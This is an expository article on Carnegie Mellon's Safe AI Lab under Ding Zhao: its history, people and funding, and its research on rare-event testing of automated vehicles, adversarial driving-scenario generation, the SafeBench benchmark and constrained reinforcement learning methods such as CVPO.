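# The CMU Safe AI Lab: Ding Zhao's research group on safe reinforcement learning

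## The lab, its people and the problem it works on

The Safe AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh studies the safety of machines that act in the physical world, mainly self-driving cars and robots, with some work in healthcare. Ding Zhao, an associate professor of mechanical engineering, directs it. The group tests automated vehicles by estimating how often they will crash when crashes are too rare to wait for. It also trains robots and vehicles by reinforcement learning (RL), while trying to keep the harm they cause within a set limit. In RL, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The group later began working on language models as well.

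The lab belongs more to engineering than to computer science. Zhao's home department is Mechanical Engineering, and he is courtesy faculty at the CMU Robotics Institute. The institute classes the group as a "collaborating lab" (*CMU Safe AI Lab*), meaning that someone outside the institute runs it but some institute members work in it. In March 2026 the lab listed one postdoc, ten doctoral students and three master's students, though at least one of the doctoral students had already graduated.

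The lab's name is easy to confuse with that of another Carnegie Mellon centre, Conceptual Research on Safe AI (CoRe Safe AI), which studies risks from future systems. The centre's *Conceptual Research on Safe AI* divides early work on AI safety into practical work, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and theoretical work on systems that did not yet exist. Zhao's lab comes out of the practical work.

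### From Michigan to Carnegie Mellon

Zhao earned his doctorate at the University of Michigan under Huei Peng, a professor of mechanical engineering. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2016), he developed a way to measure a vehicle's crash rate in simulation by making dangerous encounters more common than they really are and then correcting the estimate. Two members of his doctoral committee, Henry Lam and David LeBlanc, continued to work on the subject. They and Zhao were the lead researchers on *Development of Evaluation Approaches and the Certificate System for AVs*, a project at Mcity, Michigan's public-private partnership for vehicle research. Lam was still writing papers with Zhao's group in Pittsburgh in 2021.

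In May 2017 Zhao was an assistant research scientist at Michigan. He and Peng promoted accelerated evaluation in a white paper, which Mcity announced in *New way to test self-driving cars could cut 99.9% of validation costs* (2017). He joined CMU in 2018. By 2021, when MIT Technology Review named him to its under-35 list for China, he was directing the Safe AI Lab, according to the magazine's *Ding Zhao*. He writes in the lab's *Rigorous Evaluation of Intelligent Robots* that he is still improving accelerated evaluation and extending it to broader conditions.

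The lab's stated mission has widened. An older version, still on the Robotics Institute's site, was to develop "reliable, explainable, verifiable, and good-for-all" learning methods for consequential applications. The current one is "Build Trustworthy AI Generalist for Critical Applications at Scale," where a generalist is a system that can handle environments it did not encounter in training. The lab now groups its projects into generalisation, decisions under critical constraints, "digital twins" (simulated copies of real systems, built where data are scarce) and physical AI for transport and healthcare.

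It is hard to tell from a slogan how much of this is new work and how much is new labelling. Testing no longer has its own heading but probably continues under digital twins, since Zhao's course covers simulation and the generation of dangerous traffic situations together. The students' stated interests have moved further from the dissertation's subject, lane changes. They include causal reasoning in foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks), robots for acute care and a digital twin of the human body.

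### Money, partners and prizes

The lab's best-documented funding is a CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a five-year grant for early-career researchers. The award, number 2047454, ran from June 2021 to the end of May 2026. Its abstract starts from the problem of Zhao's dissertation, which is that a system fit for the road or the clinic must fail extremely rarely, so tests under natural conditions produce almost nothing but successes and reveal little about the failures. Zhao promised evaluation methods for deep learning systems, RL systems and larger systems built from several modules, and planned to validate them on the sensing and decision-making parts of real autonomous systems. The lab was turning to safe training at the time, but its main public grant was still for evaluation.

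Industry support is harder to establish. In his dissertation, Zhao thanks engineers at Ford and collaborators at the parts maker Denso by name, which is good evidence that they worked together but not that the companies funded him. In 2021, MIT Technology Review named Ford, Uber, Toyota, Shanghai Motor and Rolls-Royce as collaborators. In his own biography, Zhao adds Google DeepMind, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Bosch, the Cleveland Clinic and the Mayo Clinic, and says he was a visiting researcher on Google DeepMind's robotics team from 2022 to 2023. Neither list gives sums or separates those that paid for research from those that shared data or took an intern, so neither can be read as a list of sponsors.

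Similarly, sources outside the lab confirm only two of the prizes, the NSF grant and the under-35 award. Zhao's biography, which his university and the NSF research community's site reproduce, is the source for the IEEE George N. Saridis Best Transactions Paper Award, the George Tallman Ladd Research Award, the Struminger Teaching Award and the awards from Ford, Qualcomm and Carnegie-Bosch. There is no particular reason to doubt these. A former student, Jiacheng Zhu, reports a Qualcomm Innovation Fellowship from 2022, which partly supports the Qualcomm award.

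### Teaching and former students

Zhao's main course is 24-784, Trustworthy AI, earlier called Trustworthy AI Autonomy. He also teaches modern control for robotics and, with colleagues from several of the university's colleges, a course on AI for the humanities. The schedule in CMU Safe AI Lab's *Trustworthy AI, Spring 2022* (2022) is a fair guide to how the group sees its field. It starts with deep learning, explainability and attacks on neural networks, moves on to RL and learning under constraints, then covers certification, digital twins and dangerous scenarios, and ends with generalisation, privacy and fairness. Students had to write a research proposal and a paper, and review each other's work as they would for a conference.

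Over a decade, Zhao wants to produce 10 future professors, train 100 industry professionals through sponsored projects and teach 1,000 students in class. In March 2026 he described himself on the lab's site as "70% x 78% x 58.4% away from the goal." Taken literally, this means he has reached 3 professors, 22 professionals and 416 students. But that is an odd way to report progress, and he may well have meant the shares already achieved, which would make the counts 7, 78 and 584.

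Two of his former students certainly count toward the ten. Mengdi Xu, who finished in 2024 with the mechanical engineering department's dissertation prize, was a postdoc at Stanford and is now an assistant professor in Beijing, according to Tsinghua University's *Xu Mengdi*. Mansur Arief, who like Zhao came to CMU from Michigan, was executive director of Stanford's Center for AI Safety from 2023 to 2025, according to *Dr. Mansur Maturidi Arief*, from King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals (KFUPM) in Saudi Arabia. KFUPM's *Dr. Mansur Arief* now lists him as an assistant professor there, working on rare-event simulation and the validation of AI systems.

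Others have gone to companies, mostly to work on things other than cars. The exception is Wenhao Ding, a teaching assistant on the 2022 course, who gives his post in *Wenhao Ding* as research scientist in the autonomous vehicle group of the chipmaker NVIDIA. Zuxin Liu, who assisted on the same course, builds language-model agents, according to Salesforce's *Zuxin Liu*. These are programs that carry out tasks under the control of a language model. Zhu is at Meta Superintelligence Labs after a postdoc at MIT. The lab's site still showed Peide Huang as a student in March 2026, but by his own account he finished in December 2024, having already started at Apple, and moved to Google DeepMind's robotics team in September 2025.

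The lab has also worked repeatedly with the group of Bo Li, a computer scientist who studies attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Li and Zhao are both co-authors of *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (2023), which KFUPM lists among Arief's papers, and of *Interpolation for Robust Learning* (2023), on which Zhu was first author.

### Reward, cost and a limit

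Most of the lab's training methods start from the same mathematical problem. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action based on what the system observes. After each action, the system receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well the task is going. Safe RL adds a *cost*, a separate number that counts violations of a safety constraint, such as 1 for every collision and 0 otherwise.

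The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a cost for each step, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, with no memory of what went before. A policy π then has two totals, which are averages over the many ways a run could go:

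$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and the discount factor γ, at most 1, can make later steps count for less. With $d$ as the *cost limit*, the largest total cost that the policy may incur on average, the problem of safe RL is

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d.$$

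A seemingly simpler alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every violation and use ordinary RL. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point per parcel and can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast. Its owner will accept an average of one contact with a pedestrian per day. (A real owner would want far fewer, but round numbers keep the arithmetic easy.) The table's last four columns show the robot's score, parcels minus penalties, for different penalties per contact.

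| Speed | Parcels a day | Contacts a day | Penalty 5 | Penalty 9 | Penalty 20 | Penalty 9, parcels worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20 | 0.1 | 19.5 | 19.1 | 18 | 59.1 |
| Medium | 30 | 1 | 25 | **21** | 10 | 81 |
| Fast | 50 | 4 | **30** | 14 | −30 | **114** |

Medium speed is the right answer because it delivers the most parcels within the limit. A penalty of 5 makes the robot drive fast and hit four people a day, while a penalty of 20 makes it drive slowly. A penalty of 9 works, but the penalty has to be between about 6.7 and 11.1, and the owner's limit of one contact a day doesn't indicate that range. If parcels become worth 3 points each, the same penalty of 9 makes the robot drive fast again, even though the limit and the pedestrians haven't changed. A fixed penalty lets enough parcel reward outweigh a contact, so raising the reward can lead to more contacts.

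The CMDP avoids this, but its limit holds only on average. Suppose medium speed delivered only 25 parcels. The best policy under the limit would then be to drive fast on roughly 23% of days and slowly on the rest, which averages one contact a day and about 27 parcels. This meets the limit exactly, even though fast days average more than one contact. Poupart (2025), in *CS885 Lecture 10*, a university lecture on constrained RL, sets out stricter alternatives. The limit can apply at every step instead of to a whole run, and it can hold always, or with high probability, instead of on average. Wei, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI*, describes safe RL as a source of guarantees for driving, robotics and healthcare, but meeting an average-cost limit doesn't guarantee that any given run will stay within it.

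The commonest way to solve the problem is the *Lagrangian method*. It keeps the penalty but lets its weight, written λ, change during training:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

Training alternates between two steps. The policy improves its reward minus λ times its cost, exactly as it would under a fixed penalty. Then the algorithm measures the cost and updates the weight:

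$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$$

where η is a step size. If the policy exceeds the cost limit, λ rises. If it has room to spare, λ falls. The designer states the limit and the algorithm looks for the exchange rate, so when parcels triple in value λ simply climbs to a higher level. The method also fits onto existing RL algorithms with few changes, and Zhao's course teaches it in that form, as an addition to two standard ones, PPO and TRPO.

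Delay causes trouble because a neural network needs many small adjustments before its behaviour changes, and meanwhile λ keeps rising in response to violations that the policy is already learning to avoid. In the robot example, suppose parcels are worth 1 point and the robot's driving always reflects the λ of three updates earlier. With η = 1 and λ starting at zero, it drives fast for six updates, over the limit each time, while λ climbs to 18, roughly double what the task needs. It then crawls for eleven updates, well inside the limit but delivering little, until λ falls to about 8 and it settles at medium speed. With η = 2, the robot never settles. λ overshoots to 30 and falls below 5, the robot starts driving fast again, and the cycle repeats.

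Real training adds noise to this because the algorithm estimates $J_c$ from a limited number of runs, so a rare collision may be missing from one batch and appear three times in the next. A smaller step size reduces the swings, but λ then takes longer to reach a useful level and the policy spends more of its training in breach of the limit. On a physical robot each of those breaches is a real collision, whereas in a simulator it only uses extra computing time.

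## Testing automated vehicles by searching for rare crashes

Simulation lets researchers study crashes without hurting anyone, but crashes are as rare in realistic simulated traffic as on real roads. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) calculated from 2013 US figures that human drivers had a police-reported crash about every 530,000 miles and a fatal one every 99 million. A simulator that copies ordinary traffic must therefore compute a great deal of uneventful driving for each crash.

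Quicker tests already existed. Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme, tests emergency braking in a fixed set of situations, but a manufacturer can tune a car to do well in those. Engineers can also search for the worst case a control system might face, which exposes its weaknesses but doesn't show how likely that case is. Zhao developed accelerated evaluation during his doctorate to try to estimate the true crash rate just as quickly.

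### From recorded lane changes to a crash rate

The lane-change study deals only with the risk that an automated car will rear-end a human-driven vehicle that cuts in front of it.

The method starts with a statistical model of how people cut in. The data came from a project that recorded ordinary driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan. Instruments on 98 of its cars recorded 403,581 lane changes, and the team kept the roughly 174,000 in which the gap was closing. It described each by the speed of the vehicle cutting in, the gap, and the time to collision (the gap divided by the speed at which it is shrinking), then fitted probability distributions to these numbers. The resulting model is $f(x)$, where $x$ is one complete lane change.

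The next step is to skew the model. The team replaced $f$ with another distribution, $f^*$, under which tight cut-ins are common, and simulated the automated car against lane changes drawn from it. The car now crashes far too often, so each crash counts only in proportion to how likely its lane change was in the recorded traffic:

$$\hat\gamma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{f^*(x_i)}$$

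Here $I(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, and the fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, or weight. A cut-in that is a thousand times as common under $f^*$ as in real traffic counts as a thousandth of a crash. On average this gives the right answer because $f^*$ cancels:

$$\int I(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{f^*(x)}\,f^*(x)\,dx=\int I(x)\,f(x)\,dx=P(\text{crash})$$

Statisticians call the technique *importance sampling*, and an idealised example shows how much it can save. Suppose the true crash probability is $p=10^{-6}$ per encounter and we want a relative standard error of 10%. With ordinary simulation the relative error after $n$ runs is about $1/\sqrt{pn}$, so we need $n=10^8$, enough to see about 100 crashes. Now suppose skewing raises the crash probability to 0.1 and every crash has weight $10^{-5}$. The average is still $0.1\times10^{-5}=10^{-6}$. The squared relative error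 is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{0.1\times(10^{-5})^2}{(10^{-6})^2}-1\right)=\frac{9}{n}$$

which reaches $0.1^2$ at $n=900$. We still see about 90 crashes, but with roughly 110,000 times fewer simulations.

The hard part is choosing $f^*$. Ideally, it would be the distribution of real crashes only, since every run would then end in a crash with the same weight and one run would be enough. But building that distribution requires knowing the crash probability, which is what we want to estimate. Zhao and colleagues approximated it using the cross-entropy method. They simulated a batch of lane changes, shifted $f^*$ towards the ones that had gone wrong, and repeated this with the new $f^*$. Batches of 500 lane changes were enough for crashes.

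The car under test was a computer model, with adaptive cruise control and an emergency brake approximated from a 2011 Volvo V60. The team estimated how often the car would crash, how often a crash would cause a moderate to fatal injury, and how often the car would enter a zone around the other vehicle, which counted as a "conflict". The team aimed for an error of at most 20% with 80% confidence.

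| Event | Ordinary driving needed (miles) | Accelerated simulation (miles) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

Importance sampling accounts for only part of these speed-ups. For conflicts, the accelerated method took 364 simulated lane changes where ordinary simulation took 5,900, a 16-fold reduction. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from simulating only the lane changes and leaving out the average 7.6 miles of driving between them. Ordinary simulation would gain the same factor if it also started at the lane change. Importance sampling does appear to help more with rarer events, since the speed-ups were larger for crashes and injuries.

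### Where the estimate breaks

The weights correct only for the difference between $f^*$ and $f$, so any error in $f$ as a model of real traffic remains in the estimate. If drivers leave dangerously small gaps twice as often as the fitted model implies, and those gaps cause all the crashes, the estimate will be half the true rate regardless of the number of simulations. The lane-change model also holds the other vehicle's speed constant during the manoeuvre. Its data show people cutting in front of human drivers, and people may behave differently when cutting in front of an automated car that they expect to brake.

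Large weights are a less obvious problem. In a variant of the idealised example, half the true risk comes from a second kind of crash, which the skewed model produces only once in 100,000 runs, each time with a weight of 0.05. A batch of 900 runs has a 99% chance of missing it. The estimate will then be about half the true value, but the error calculated from the sample will still be 10%. If the second kind turns up once, the estimate jumps to more than 50 times the true rate. Actually getting the error down to 10% would take about 2.5 million runs.

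The lane-change study meets some of the conditions for this, because the team fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the inverse of the gap but sampled from one with a thinner tail. The tightest cut-ins therefore carry the largest weights. Even so, the accelerated estimate converged to the ordinary one, at least in the check on conflicts.

If $f^*$ gives zero probability to some kind of crash that does occur under $f$, no number of runs will find it. Zhao and colleagues state the condition that rules this out, but it covers only crashes that the model can express, and a lane-change model, for example, has no pedestrians in it. It is also harder to guess in advance where learned driving systems will fail. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from Zhao's and Bo Li's groups, cites earlier work by Zhao's group as showing that classical importance sampling may consistently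 underestimate the risk of complex systems.

Three numbers can describe a cut-in but not two cars negotiating a junction, so one way to widen the traffic model is to build it from smaller pieces. *Extracting Traffic Primitives Directly from Naturalistically Logged Data for Self-Driving Applications* (Wang and Zhao, 2017) cuts driving records into "traffic primitives", short stretches in which the pattern of movement stays the same. It uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that assumes a hidden sequence of patterns produced the record and estimates where each one ends, without anyone labelling the patterns first. *Understanding V2V Driving Scenarios through Traffic Primitives* (Wang, Zhang and Zhao, 2018) extracted more than 4,000 primitives from 976 encounters between vehicles and sorted them into 20 kinds. In *Multi-Vehicle Interaction Scenarios Generation with Interpretable Traffic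 Primitives and Gaussian Process Regression* (2019), the cuts usually fall where the trend in a vehicle's speed changes. At one junction, for example, two cars first approach each other, one speeding up and the other slowing down, and then the first drives straight on while the second turns left. The primitives can then be used to generate new encounters.

### From crash rates to generated crashes

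By 2020 the group was also working on a different problem, which was to produce dangerous situations directly. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, define a scenario $x$ as a static environment (roads, signs, lights), the starting conditions of the other road users, and their behaviour over time. A generator draws scenarios from a distribution $p_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the aim is to find

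$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[g(F(x))\big]$$

where $F(x)$ is what the automated vehicle does in scenario $x$ and $g$ scores how dangerous the result is.

The survey sorts generators by the information they use. *Data-driven* generators use only recorded traffic. They replay the recordings, vary them at random, or train a model to produce similar traffic, so their scenarios tend to be realistic but rarely include crashes. *Adversarial* generators use the vehicle's responses to look for situations in which it fails, such as a pedestrian stepping out at the worst moment. The survey includes Zhao's importance sampling in this category. *Knowledge-based* generators add rules from outside the data, such as that vehicles can't overlap and should follow the lane's direction. According to the survey, most methods available in 2022 could not generate scenarios that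 were both realistic and dangerous.

Ding, Chen and colleagues built a typical adversarial generator in *Learning to Collide* (2020). It uses reinforcement learning to control the traffic and treats the car as part of the environment. In the main experiment, the car turns at a junction and meets a cyclist. The generator receives the car's route and target speed, then chooses where the cyclist starts, which way the cyclist faces, and how close the car must come before the cyclist sets off. It makes these choices in order, and each depends on the ones before it. A small neural network supplies the mean and spread of a normal distribution for each choice.

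The scenario then runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The generator's reward is minus the distance between car and cyclist, plus 10 for a collision, and minus 20 if the cyclist starts within 3 metres of the car's route. The 20-point penalty discourages scenarios where the cyclist simply appears in front of the car, which would be an unreasonable test. After each batch of 16 scenarios, REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, adjusts the networks to make high-reward choices more likely. A small bonus for randomness discourages the generator from settling on particular choices too early.

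After training on ten routes, the generator placed cyclists in plausibly dangerous positions on four new ones, to the left of the junction for left turns and to the right for right turns. It caused collisions more often than random sampling or a hand-designed scenario did, and it needed far less computation than an exhaustive search. However, a simple controller drove the car along a set path, so making it hit a cyclist was probably not very hard. The generator also tends to converge on one solution. A cyclist could come from either side of the road, but a single normal distribution settles on one side, and repeated training runs produced different solutions.

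This approach doesn't estimate how often the car would crash in real traffic. The distribution of real traffic, $f$, doesn't appear in the generator's objective, so even if a generator causes a collision in 90% of its scenarios, we can't tell whether the car would crash once a week or once a century. In principle we could weight the generated crashes as before, but that would require a realistic model of cyclists and a generator that covers every kind of crash. A generator that has converged on the left side of the road will almost never sample the right. Generated crashes are still useful for finding faults, for training, and for giving several systems the same hard test.

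### SafeBench

SafeBench was the group's attempt at such a common test. Researchers had been evaluating their generators on different simulators, vehicles and routes, which made the results hard to compare. The platform runs on CARLA and has four modules. The *ego vehicle* module holds the simulated car and its sensors, the *agent* module trains and runs the driving systems, the *scenario* module generates the traffic, and the *evaluation* module computes the scores.

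There are eight scenarios, taken from the US road-safety agency's list of common situations before a crash:

- an obstacle on a straight road, or while turning
- changing lanes, or passing another vehicle
- another vehicle running a red light
- an unprotected left turn, a right turn, or negotiating a crossing

Each has ten routes, on which Xu and colleagues ran four generators. *Learning to Collide* and AdvSim, which alters the paths of surrounding vehicles, are adversarial. They class the other two as knowledge-based: CARLA's own rule-based generator, combined with a grid search, and a method that optimises trajectories under physical constraints. The four generators produced 3,140 scenarios, and Xu and colleagues kept the 2,352 in which at least two of four test drivers collided.

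Before the selection, *Learning to Collide* caused a collision in 49% of its scenarios, the lowest rate of the four, compared with 73% for constrained trajectory optimisation. It was designed for situations such as meeting an obstacle while turning, but there it caused a collision in only 14% of scenarios, compared with 63% for the rule-based generator. The likely reason for these low rates is that the car being tested had this time learned to drive by reinforcement learning. The rule-based generator also had the largest share of scenarios that survived the selection, 86%, so hand-written rules were a stronger baseline than the 2020 experiment had suggested.

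The test drivers were four reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO, SAC, TD3 and DDPG, trained only on ordinary traffic. Each came in four versions that differed in what the car could observe, from four basic numbers to a camera image. Ten metrics measured their driving:

- for safety, collisions, red lights run, stop signs run and distance driven off the road
- for functionality, how closely the car kept to its route, how much of it the car completed and how long that took
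- for etiquette, acceleration, turning rate and lane incursions

The overall score is a weighted sum in which collisions count most. These are the scores of the versions with basic observations:

| Algorithm | Ordinary scenarios | Safety-critical scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 |
| TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 |
| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 |
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 |

In the safety-critical scenarios, PPO collided 60% of the time and SAC 83%. SAC finished its routes fastest, while PPO completed the largest share of each route but ran the most red lights. The platform can also test perception separately. Placing vehicles in awkward positions cut one older object-recognition model's accuracy score from 0.81 to 0.40.

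The four drivers score lower on the safety-critical scenarios than on ordinary ones partly because the researchers chose those scenarios by running the same drivers and keeping the cases in which they crashed. The scenarios would be a fairer test of a new driving system, although the selection also discards any in which only one of the four crashed.

Xu and colleagues also see a trade-off between ordinary and safety-critical driving, because SAC is best at the first and worst at the second. The evidence is thin, and the results have no error bars. PPO scores only about 0.01 lower than SAC in ordinary traffic but more than 0.1 higher in dangerous traffic, and DDPG is poor at both. A proper test would train one system on more and more dangerous scenarios and check whether its ordinary driving gets worse. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) comes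 closer to this. Its planner, trained partly on generated collisions, scored 0.415 on a composite measure in collision scenarios, against 0.336 for the nearest learned alternative, and kept its performance in regular driving. The trade-off therefore seems avoidable.

SafeBench did not test any commercial driving system, and its developers say that track tests remain necessary before deployment. Newer generators give the tester more control. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (Chen, Kung and colleagues, 2025) presents a generator, built from real driving logs, that lets a user specify the type of collision and the time until it happens, such as a side collision in three seconds. The generated scenarios made existing planners fail more often, and fine-tuning on them made planners more robust. However, the generator doesn't show how often the specified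 collisions occur in real driving.

### What a large fleet changes

All this work assumes that data on dangerous driving are scarce, which was fair in 2016 but is less so now. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets.

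That works out at about 180 injury crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 7% by the formula from the idealised example. Importance sampling therefore isn't needed to find out how often this fleet has had such crashes. Waymo's figures imply only about three crashes that caused a serious injury, so the true rate of those could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the measured rate to three times it. Even the top of that range is far below the human benchmark, so the fleet data support the claim that the cars are safer than people, but they don't measure the risk of the worst crashes precisely. At the 2013 rate for human drivers, seeing 100 fatal crashes would take about 10 billion miles.

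The comparison with human drivers also depends on the benchmark. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the reduction in that study was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Waymo's own injury figures, San Francisco has the larger reduction, 90% compared with 71% in Phoenix. The two analyses evidently count different crashes, but the reversal is still odd.

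Fleet data could also fix one weakness of accelerated evaluation, since 271 million miles of sensor recordings would make a much better traffic model than data from 98 cars in Ann Arbor. Fleet data is less useful for testing a car that has not yet driven. A company without a fleet has no such data, and a fleet's record covers only the software and roads it used at the time. *KG-ASG* (2026), a paper on a recent scenario generator, still cites the rarity of critical events as a reason not to rely on mileage alone. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company examines tens of billions of simulated miles, in which other traffic reacts to the car, because it can't find every rare event on the road.

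*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after incidents in construction zones, and that the company suspended freeway rides nationwide. Several cars had entered a closed construction area. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, so the incidents would not have counted toward a crash rate, and the company's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways anyway. A simulator could have exposed the fault beforehand, but only if someone had included a construction closure and counted driving into it as a failure even without a collision.

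## Training policies that keep within a safety limit

The lab also developed ways to train policies that keep within a safety limit. One of the earliest, the robust cross-entropy method of 2020, learns a model of how the surroundings respond to the robot's actions, tries out many candidate plans in that model, rejects those likely to break a safety constraint, and picks the most rewarding of the rest.

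### Constrained Variational Policy Optimization

Most of the lab's later methods train a policy directly. The usual tool for this, the Lagrangian method, adjusts the penalty weight λ in small steps as violations occur, so λ tends to overshoot. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method, CVPO, that avoids these small steps. In each round of training, CVPO first calculates a better policy and the λ it needs, then updates the neural network.

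The calculation uses two estimates for every state $s$ and action $a$. $Q_r(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy from then on, and $Q_c(s,a)$ is the total cost to expect. Separate neural networks learn both from stored experience. The first half of each round, the *E-step*, uses them to reweight the old policy:

$$q(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}{Z(s)}\exp\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

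Here $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and η controls how strongly the new distribution $q$ favours the better actions.

Suppose a delivery robot can cut through a crowd or go around it, and the old policy does each half the time. Cutting through has $Q_r=10$ and $Q_c=8$, while going around has $Q_r=6$ and $Q_c=1$. With η = 2, the formula gives:

| | Probability of cutting through | Expected reward | Expected cost |
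|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.50 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| λ = 0 | 0.88 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| λ = 0.83 | 0.29 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| λ = 1 | 0.18 | 6.7 | 2.3 |

If the cost limit is 3, λ = 1 is stricter than necessary and λ = 0.83 is about right. A larger η keeps $q$ closer to the old policy. At η = 20 and λ = 0, for example, the probability of cutting through would rise only from 0.50 to 0.55.

CVPO finds λ and η together by solving

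$$\min_{\lambda,\eta\ge 0}\;\lambda d+\eta\,\varepsilon_E+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\exp\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right)\right]$$

where $d$ is the cost limit and $\varepsilon_E$ is the furthest that $q$ may move from the old policy. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The problem is convex, which means that it has no false minima for a solver to get stuck in. Standard software can therefore find the best λ for the current estimates in every round, and nobody has to choose a step size for it.

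The second half of the round, the *M-step*, uses ordinary supervised learning to train the policy network to give high probability to the actions that are likely under $q$. A second bound, $\varepsilon_M$, limits how much the policy can change in one round. When Liu and colleagues removed this bound, the policy overfitted to the latest batch of data. It exceeded the cost limit in one task and earned less reward in two others.

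### What CVPO guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that the E-step finds the best distribution within both the cost limit and the permitted distance, if one exists. If the robot could lower the probability of cutting through only from 0.50 to 0.35 in one round, no such distribution would exist, because the expected cost would still be 3.45 and no λ would bring it down to 3. CVPO reduces this risk by making $\varepsilon_M$ smaller than $\varepsilon_E$. After one bad network update to a policy within the limit, the old policy is then still close enough for the next E-step to reach.

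They also prove an upper bound on the cost of the new policy, but it is loose. With their discount factor of 0.99, the bound allows the policy to exceed the limit by at least 100 times the largest change in expected future cost that the update causes in any one state. The bound does restrict how far a single update can push the cost over the limit, but it would not be much use for certifying that a robot is safe.

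In practice, CVPO depends on accurate cost estimates from $Q_c$, because the solver finds the best λ for those estimates even if they are wrong. CVPO also has to convert a limit per run into a limit on $Q_c$, and the conversion assumes that violations are equally likely at every step. Liu and colleagues call better estimates of future violations an important open problem.

### Tests on simulated robots

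The experiments used five simulated tasks, with 10 training runs per task from different random starting points. In one, a car earns reward for driving fast around a circle and incurs a cost when it leaves a safe strip narrower than the circle. In the other four, a car or a simpler "point" robot has to reach a series of buttons while avoiding obstacles. Two of these tasks have only fixed obstacles, and two also have moving ones.

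CVPO reached the same reward with 100 to 1,000 times fewer violations during training than three *on-policy* methods, which discard their data after each update. CVPO is *off-policy*, meaning it reuses old data, so it would need far fewer trials even if its way of finding λ were no better. Off-policy Lagrangian methods are a fairer comparison because they also reuse data and had the same networks for estimating reward and cost. CVPO kept to the limit better than these methods while still earning a high reward. In the last fifth of training, at least three quarters of its measured costs were below the limit.

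CVPO requires extra computation because it has to sample many actions for each state and solve an optimisation problem in every round. This is probably worthwhile on a physical robot, but less clearly so in a simulator.

### Why recorded data make cost hard to estimate

CVPO still learns by trial and error, so it has to cause some violations before it can avoid them. Offline safe RL learns only from recorded data, so the training itself is harmless. But the data comes from other policies, often unknown ones, and the new policy will take actions that those policies rarely or never took. This makes it hard to estimate whether the new policy will keep within the safety limit, and there are no new trials to correct the estimate.

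Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* why estimation errors matter more for cost than for reward. If every reward estimate is a quarter too low, the best policy still ranks first. But cost has to stay below a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and a policy's true cost is 12. An estimate that is a quarter too low gives 9, so the algorithm relaxes the penalty on an unsafe policy. If the true cost is 9, an estimate that is a quarter too high gives 11.25, so the algorithm makes a safe policy more conservative.

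The content of the recordings matters too. Liu and colleagues compare the highest reward among recorded runs within the limit with the highest among runs at or above it. If the unsafe runs earn more, an algorithm that maximises reward will tend to copy them. To test this, they deleted the high-reward unsafe runs from two datasets and trained three ordinary offline methods, which ignore cost. Average normalised cost fell from 3.58 to 0.97 for one method, from 4.20 to 0.85 for another and from 1.08 to 0.28 for the third. Two of the three also lost reward. Filtering the data can therefore achieve much of what a safety constraint does, at least when the recordings include enough good safe runs.

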